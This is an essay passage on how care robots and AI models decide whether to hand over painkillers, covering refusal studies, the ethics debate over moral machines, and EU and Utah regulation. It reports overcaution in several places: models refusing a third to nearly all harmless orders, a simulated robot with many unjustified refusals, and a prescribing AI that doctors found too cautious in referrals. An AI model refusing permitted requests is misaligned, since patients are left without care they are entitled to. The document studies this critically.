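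Han and colleagues gave the scenes to ten models that can interpret images, most of them small and all used in robotics. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. The main analysis sorts actions under ten norms for household robots, such as safety, honesty and following the owner's commands. The norms don't include autonomy, the value that matters most when a patient refuses a drug, so the results show little about it.

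The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models chose a matching action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when their usual choice already reflected that value, but only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent of the time when it conflicted with their usual choice. Picking at random would have scored about 20 per cent. This was partly because the models failed to identify which value an action served, but even when they identified it correctly, they followed the instruction less than 30 per cent of the time.

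A medication scene in this format might show a man slipping his evening tablet back into its packet while his daughter lays the table. The robot could tell her, ask him about it later in private, or carry on clearing up. The results suggest that many of these models would tend to tell her, often even when instructed to put his privacy first. A care home that set its robot's character with a typed sentence could therefore have less control than the owner of the Dublin robot, whose three numbers were at least used in every decision.

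Training helped far more than instructions. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smaller models on part of the collection, its success in the conflicting cases rose from 18 to 78 per cent on scenes that weren't in its training data. Adjustable values therefore look feasible for a language model, but a developer would have to adjust them, since a resident or a nurse can't retrain a model.

### Ways of saying no

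A robot that refuses must also decide how to word its refusal, as Briggs and colleagues argued. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym to study this. A robot receives commands of uncertain risk and can comply, refuse bluntly, refuse with a neutral explanation, refuse with sympathy, refuse and offer a safer alternative, ask for clarification, or simply propose something else.

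They also asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to rate a robot's responses to ten risky requests. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot either complies, refuses and says it is worried that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with sympathy and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Participants rated the sympathetic refusals as the most empathic and the refusals that offered an alternative as the safest.

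Nobody rated a blunt refusal, so the ratings don't show how much difference the kinder wording made. People may have trusted the robot mainly because it refused to do something dangerous. Every request was also clearly risky, so most people would want the robot to refuse.

The simulated robots learned by trial and error, and they did much better when they could ask questions or propose alternatives. Without those two options, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent, and a score for refusing at the right times fell from 0.81 to 0.46 out of 1.

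The simulation's treatment of trust is less convincing. Accidents lower the simulated person's trust, while safe outcomes and explained refusals raise it. Refusing a safe request doesn't lower trust, though a blunt refusal does worsen the person's mood. One trained robot refused about 19 times per episode, and 22 per cent of its refusals were unjustified, yet average trust was 0.98 out of 1. A robot that simply refused whenever risk exceeded a fixed level made about 11 refusals, 9 per cent of them unjustified, and average trust was 0.26. The trained robot caused far fewer accidents, which probably explains much of the difference. But a real patient would soon stop trusting a robot that kept explaining sympathetically why she couldn't have a tablet that was due.

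An alternative helps only if it meets the person's need. Paster and colleagues describe Mohammed, a care home resident with depression and breathing problems, who asks a robot to help him relax and fetch his bag. The robot suspects that the bag contains cigarettes, which the home forbids, so it offers him chewing gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that refusing may worsen his depression and that he may only want his phone. Scheutz's patient had not taken up the offer of a more comfortable position, and a second offer, to move the pillows, would not have helped someone in agony, however kindly the robot phrased it.

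### The patient who should get the tablet

A robot that refused everything would violate none of Nakao and Takemoto's principles, so Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each of their 270 orders as a harmless one and counted how often the models refused those. The models refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless orders on average, and most refused less than a tenth. There was no overall link between refusing harmful orders and refusing harmless ones, so a model can be safe and still useful.

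Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly half. The reminder to behave responsibly raised one small medical model's refusals of harmless orders from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent, which would have made a robot under its control safe but almost useless.

But the harmless orders are deliberately easy, because each had to comply with all nine principles and so involved no trade-off. A request for pain relief requires weighing the drug's risk against leaving the patient in pain. A model could therefore refuse every harmful order, carry out every harmless one and still refuse morphine to every patient who asked for it.

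Doing so can cause a lot of harm. In the earlier example of a patient cut off from the supervisor, one tablet prevented four hours of pain, and a serious reaction was as bad as 2,000 hours of pain. Suppose that patients request a painkiller 1,000 times, that five of these requests are dangerous, and that granting a dangerous one brings a 1 in 5 chance of a serious reaction. Granting a dangerous request then does as much harm, on average, as 400 hours of pain, and refusing a safe one leaves the patient in pain for four hours. The refusal rates below are also invented, but they fall within the range that Nakao and Takemoto found for their own orders.

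| Robot | Dangerous requests granted | Safe requests refused | Expected harm, in hours of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 100% | 0% | 2,000 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 3,980 |
| Fairly strict | 24% | 12% | about 960 |
| Very strict | 6% | 33% | about 1,430 |

The very strict robot grants a quarter as many dangerous requests as the fairly strict one, so it would score much better on a test made up only of such requests. But it does about 50% more harm overall, nearly all of it to patients who should have had their tablets. If 12 or more of the 1,000 requests are dangerous, the very strict robot does less harm than the other, so a robot that is too strict for a surgical ward might be right for an addiction clinic. People who think no amount of pain can outweigh a death will reject the calculation, but they should still want to know how many patients the robot leaves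 in pain for no reason.

Some evidence suggests that models differ in the pain treatment they recommend. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gave the same written cases to four open-weight models and asked each to rate the pain and choose a type of painkiller. One recommended strong opioids in 28 per cent of its answers and another in 51 per cent. In a pilot that included the patient's own pain rating, two of the models repeated that number every time. Carers should usually believe patients about their pain, but a robot that only repeats the number will undertreat a stoical patient who rates her pain at three but winces whenever she moves.

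Refusals can also come from a failure to understand. Qiu and colleagues describe a field trial in which a conversational robot gave only a stock reply to many of the users' remarks because its software couldn't classify them with confidence. A stock reply is merely annoying in a chat, but a patient who gets one after mumbling a request for a painkiller has in effect been refused, even though nobody decided to refuse her.

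When in doubt, a care robot should often ask a question, but current models seem poor at recognizing when to hold back. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models 6,069 instructions that were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption. The best model held back on 39.0 per cent of them, and a Gemini model designed for robots on 16.5 per cent. If a robot controlled by such a model were told to bring "the white tablets" from a cupboard with two kinds, it would probably pick one without asking.

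*CATWAY* (2026) proposes that a robot choose between carrying out an instruction, asking about it and refusing, with thresholds that depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. It also criticizes a recent benchmark for scoring asking and refusing as the same outcome. The difference matters to a patient who wants a painkiller, because she can answer "Is this the same pain as this morning?" in ten seconds and may then get the tablet, whereas a refusal leaves her without it unless she has the strength to argue.

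A better test would keep the patient's request the same and change the facts. In the first version, the woman with the hip operation would ask for codeine at four, two hours before the dose is due. In the second she would ask at six, when it is due, and in the third she would ask at six but mention a new pain in her chest. The robot should decline the first request and tell her when she can have the tablet, grant the second, and get help at once in the third. A robot that always refused or always obeyed could not pass all three.

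## The proposal to keep moral decisions out of care robots

A hospital could avoid many of the problems with language models by giving its robots no moral decisions to make. The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins recommend this in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral questions without a person's input at the time. They think robots can be safe and useful in hospitals without this ability, and that the people who want to build it have not yet given a good reason.

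Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Its eight contributors, including the Andersons, answer separately and often disagree with one another.

### The reasons for building moral machines

Scheutz and other machine ethicists argue that robots will inevitably face morally charged situations and so will need moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot can be in such a situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog could hurt someone in a care home, so its trainers make it reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to the operator, who decides what to do.

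The philosopher Fabio Fossa, a contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, replies that Corti proves little because it only supports a person's decision. If the emergency service automated the operator's job too, the software would take over a task that requires moral judgement when a person does it. A robot that reads the codeine log to a nurse is like Corti, but one that decides alone whether to open the drawer is not. The roboticist Alan Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, noting that the only ones at the time were a few laboratory prototypes.

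Machine ethicists also say that robots need morals so that they don't hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people already prevent harm from machines that have no morals. Manufacturers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is to prevent harm, they say, engineers should call the robot safe. Calling it moral may lead patients to believe that it cares about them.

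Fossa's answer to this proposal is the most relevant to medication. He imagines a woman who is very weak but of sound mind and decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. Nothing unsafe has happened, but many people would say the robot has wronged her. The same goes for a robot that gives a patient a harmless drug she has refused. A designer could add a rule to stop when the patient refuses, and the critics would presumably welcome it. But that rule exists to respect her decision, so even a simple care robot needs to be designed for more than safety.

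Another argument for giving robots moral competence is that complex robots will behave in ways their engineers can't predict, and so will need it in situations nobody foresaw. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but its unpredictability is harmless because it only plays Go. The philosopher Erica Neely objects that a general-purpose robot can't be confined like that. For medicines, however, designers can restrict the robot's access to the drugs by fitting its medicine drawer with a timed lock, like a pill dispenser's, and still let it talk about anything.

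Some machine ethicists expect the public to trust robots more if they have morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is inconsistent to ask people to trust a machine that was given morals because it is unpredictable. They prefer transparent algorithms, codes of conduct for designers and certification of the development process. Winfield also doubts that morals would increase trust. He thinks an elderly woman should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and that she may come to trust it if it does what it said. A simple dispenser could do this more easily than a robot with a learned principle.

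The remaining arguments are that robots could reason about morality better than people do, because they are impartial and never tire, and that building them would teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody can show a robot reasons better without an agreed standard of moral truth, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Neely thinks this loss of skill unlikely, since people with calculators still do some arithmetic themselves. The worry seems more serious for nurses, because a nurse who has spent years confirming a robot's suggestions may be slow to notice when one is wrong for a particular patient. Learning about morality is a reason to build prototypes, as Winfield does, but not a reason to sell them to care homes.

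### A fourth glass of wine

Machine ethicists also hope that a moral robot could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but a breathalyser in her car stops it from starting. In another, an elderly person at home asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. If the robot obeys, it might be contributing to poor health, or it might be a good robot for doing what its user asked.

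The Andersons reply, in Poulsen and colleagues, that the request for wine raises an ordinary conflict between prima facie duties. Respect for autonomy favours fetching the wine, preventing harm may favour refusing, and a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts should settle the conflict. They add that the patient's doctor would have an important say. She might have told the robot to contact her if the patient drank more than a certain amount within a certain time, because drinking that much could be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with a medicine. In that case, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.

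In this answer the robot's behaviour depends almost entirely on the doctor's instruction. A machine that can count glasses and make a telephone call could follow that instruction without any ethical principle, which is close to what the critics recommend. The principle matters only if the doctor has left no instruction, and then the result depends on what the principle was trained on. Reusing GenEth's rule for reminders would be a mistake, because any advantage in preventing harm satisfies that rule. If someone scored a glass of wine as slightly harmful, the robot would have to refuse the first glass as well as the fourth. The Andersons would presumably collect new verdicts about drinking, but ethicists may well disagree about the fourth glass, and the Andersons would not let machines act alone where there is no consensus.

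Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. If its job is to look after the person's health, it should probably refuse, because someone who agreed to have such a robot has agreed to some paternalism. If its job is only to do physical tasks for the person, it should bring the wine, as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its owner points it at. She qualifies the first answer by noting that patients may withdraw from treatment, and that for someone in palliative care the pleasure of the wine may matter more than the damage it does. She concludes that a care robot might do better with moral reasoning, since it could take such things into account.

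However, Neely infers too much from consent. A woman who accepted a robot to remind her to take her tablets has not agreed to let it ration her wine. Poulsen is stricter than Neely and wants designers to ensure that wellbeing always comes before pleasure. This seems to rule out the fourth glass of wine, even for a competent adult who knows the risk. These answers differ enough to support the critics' claim that nobody has a clear test for a good robot.

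### Moving the decision to the designer

A robot without moral reasoning still has to respond somehow when its user asks for wine. Millar's argument about devices implies that whoever chose the response made a moral decision, even if they only programmed the robot to stop serving after three glasses. The critics' proposal therefore moves the moral decision from the robot to that person, who makes it in advance.

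Leaving moral decisions to designers instead of the robot is often an improvement. Designers can take months over a question a robot would have to answer in seconds. They can consult patients and nurses, and a regulator can inspect the result before anyone relies on it. Simple limits may also be harder to corrupt. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield reports that he and Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. Any robot can be hacked, but a mechanical limit on how many tablets can leave the drawer would survive that kind of attack.

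The drawback is that designers can't see the patient. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas describes today's care robots as following rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", with the ethical principles behind the rules existing only in the programmers' heads. This works when few facts matter. Suppose a robot needs to know only whether a dose is due, whether the pain is new, whether the patient is drowsy and whether a nurse can be reached. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 possible situations, and a committee could discuss every one. The ten conditions in the Andersons' value-driven robot give 1,024, and 20 conditions would give more than a million. Designers would have to cover most of those with general rules and risk conflicts like the one in ALMI's rules between the fall and the smoke alarm.

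Keeping moral reasoning out of a care robot is sensible when the robot has one narrow job. The policy gets harder to follow as families ask the same robot to cook, lift, chat and hand out tablets.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also call for a moratorium on selling robots marketed as having ethical reasoning skills. Winfield thought this premature in 2019 because nobody was selling such robots. The problem by 2026 is that the moratorium depends on what a company claims. It would not cover a robot whose language model decides whether to hand over a painkiller if the company made no claims about the robot's ethics, but it would cover a robot like the Andersons', whose principle anyone can read. A limit on what a robot may decide alone would be more useful.

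### Who does which part of giving a painkiller

Van Wynsberghe's own proposal for designing care robots adapts value-sensitive design, an established method for building human values into technology from the start. She takes the values from care ethics and calls the result care-centred value-sensitive design. She first set it out in *Designing Robots for Care* (2012) and extended it beyond health care in *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016).

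The method relies on the care ethicist Joan Tronto's account of care as a practice with four stages. Someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for meeting it, someone does the work, and the person who receives the care shows whether it has helped. Each stage has a matching quality: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. Designers first observe how people carry out a practice without a robot and who has which role. They then describe the robot, work out how it would change the practice, compare the two versions, and recommend changes to the robot's design or use.

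In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) distinguish activities that matter for a result outside them, like driving to work, from activities that matter for their own sake, like having a drink with friends. Lifting a patient out of bed is both kinds of activity. It gets the patient safely into the wheelchair, but while the nurse is lifting, the patient also learns to trust her, and may later be more honest about symptoms and more willing to take medicine. They conclude that a robot may do the part that aims at a result, provided it doesn't take over the part in which the relationship forms.

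The proposal doesn't discuss painkillers, but its method is easy to apply to the woman who wants her codeine, if she is on a ward with a nurse.

| Stage | Nurse alone | Nurse and robot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | sees her wince and asks about the pain | robot passes on her request; nurse asks about the pain |
| Taking responsibility | decides whether to give the tablet | nurse decides |
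| Doing the work | fetches, checks and records it | robot fetches, checks and records it |
| Seeing whether it helped | comes back later to ask | robot asks after an hour; nurse comes if the pain hasn't eased |

The nurse avoids a walk to the cupboard and some paperwork, and the log is probably more accurate. But if she decides from the nurses' station, she misses a visit to the bedside, where she might have noticed slurred speech or a swollen leg. A designer who compared these gains and losses could require her to see the patient, at least by video, before approving an opioid.

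*Care ethics and the transformation of care* argues that a machine that detects signs of distress isn't attentive in Tronto's sense, because attentiveness includes recognizing that another person's need makes a moral claim on you. This matters in practice because a nurse who has seen a patient in agony will find it hard to walk away, whereas an alert can go unread. The robot should therefore keep calling until a person answers.

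The method helps less with the decision itself. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* points out that van Wynsberghe seems to assume that care values and a detailed description of the context will resolve any conflict. But even a complete description of the ward, the nurse and the patient would not settle whether the patient's pain outweighs the danger of an early dose. The method is useful for showing who should weigh the two, but the nurse still has to weigh them. There is also little evidence about how well the method works. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported that no empirical study had yet followed it, although designers often cite it. In a Delft thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) has since worked on putting it into practice.

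### When no nurse is available

If only a nurse may decide, the patient has to wait for one. Suppose a nurse visits a man at home at eight in the morning and eight in the evening, and his robot may not give him a painkiller without her. If his pain is equally likely to start at any time, he will wait six hours on average and up to twelve.

A nurse on the telephone would shorten the wait, but this would require more staff. In an invented example, a service covers 200 homes, and each sends three requests a day. At five minutes each, the 600 decisions take 50 hours of nursing time a day, or slightly more than two nurses on the telephone around the clock. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) reports that about 3.4 million people in Germany needed care in 2017, served by 1.15 million staff and four to five million relatives, and that forecasters expect the shortage of nurses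 to get worse. Poulsen and the Andersons cite such shortages as a reason to build robots that can make some moral decisions.

The nurse or doctor can instead rely on an as-needed prescription. This fits the critics' proposal well, since the robot only follows a rule, but it fits care ethics less well. Van Wynsberghe stresses that a person's needs can change from one hour to the next, and cites Tronto's warning that an institution treating needs as fixed will probably do harm.

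The division of work is therefore good if clinicians review the limits often and someone answers when a request falls outside them. Otherwise, forbidding robots to make moral decisions amounts to telling them to withhold the drug. That may be the right default for morphine, but whoever imposes it should consider how many hours patients may be left in pain.

### Responsibility for a wrong dose

The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the country's government and parliament, holds that only persons can act morally and bear responsibility. A robot may find an unexpected way to reach a goal, but it can't responsibly choose the goal. The council thinks robots should complement human carers and never replace them, and it avoids the term "nursing robot" for that reason. It also wants clear structures that show who is responsible for what, and checks that those people take responsibility.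 The Andersons agree that a machine can't be blamed, and they want to hold its designers and builders responsible.

When a robot gives medication, people other than its "designers and builders" can be responsible for harm. Suppose the robot gives the woman her codeine at four and she becomes drowsy and falls. If the software lost the record of her noon dose, the manufacturer is at fault. If a nurse entered an interval of four hours when the doctor had ordered six, the nurse is at fault. If the nurse approved the tablet because the log looked complete and she had no reason to doubt it, blaming her merely because she made the final decision would be unfair. If the hospital expected her to approve 80 requests a shift, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set that target.

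A wrongly withheld dose is harder to trace than an overdose. An overdose may put a patient in intensive care and lead to an investigation, but a withheld painkiller usually leads only to a bad night. If the robot records only the tablets it gives, it leaves no evidence of the refusal. It should log every request, its answer and the reason, much as an analgesia pump records presses that produce no dose.

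Liability law is similarly uneven. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective robot won't need to prove that its maker was careless, but will still have to show a defect and the damage it caused. A patient who spent a night in pain and recovered would probably find that hard.

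### What the law allows in late 2026

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, how a product is regulated depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do. Software that informs treatment decisions is generally a medical device, while a robot that only carries a tray is not. An independent body usually has to assess such software before the manufacturer can sell it. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill a patient.

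The EU AI Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment. The system must then be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. These oversight rules do not require a person to approve every decision, so a robot could hand over a tablet by itself, provided that a suitable person could monitor it and intervene.

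These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, a manufacturer in Europe must meet the device rules but not the AI Act's oversight requirements.

In the United States, state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Utah can waive its own rules for companies that want to test AI, and in January 2026 it did so for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The federal Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*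 (2026).

A patient proves their identity, chooses a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, and answers questions about side effects and changes in health. The AI then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. The company plans to have doctors check every case at first, then a 10 per cent sample, and finally a random sample. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the programme's reputation for prescribing without doctors is premature.

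Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, who found 31 per cent of the referrals too cautious. Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about six that the first doctor wanted more information about and unnecessarily held back about nine. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, so these figures are only a rough guide.

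The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The state kept the programme but dropped two drugs from it.

Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions in Utah, cannot renew painkillers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out controlled and addictive substances, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes pain management drugs. Critics of the programme had worried that people with addictions would trick the software. The exclusion is prudent, but it means that Doctronic's results provide no evidence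 about how well an AI judges requests for pain relief.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah approved in October 2026. One, from August AI, also renews prescriptions, again only for drugs that aren't controlled. Another, from Nolla Health, lets an AI write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10 per cent once a month. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), every prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

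That is a poor example of the clear responsibility the German Ethics Council wants, because a name on a form doesn't show that anyone made the decision. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, which should help to compensate an injured patient. But the health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error harms someone.

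A care robot may not need a waiver like Utah's. Doctronic's AI helps decide whether a patient may have another three months of a drug, whereas the robot with the codeine decides whether the woman may have one tablet now. If it releases a tablet at six, within the limits her doctor set, it isn't prescribing, and ordinary dispensers already do this. If she asks at four, a licensed prescriber has to change the limit first. A hospital or care home may still have its own rules about who can give drugs.
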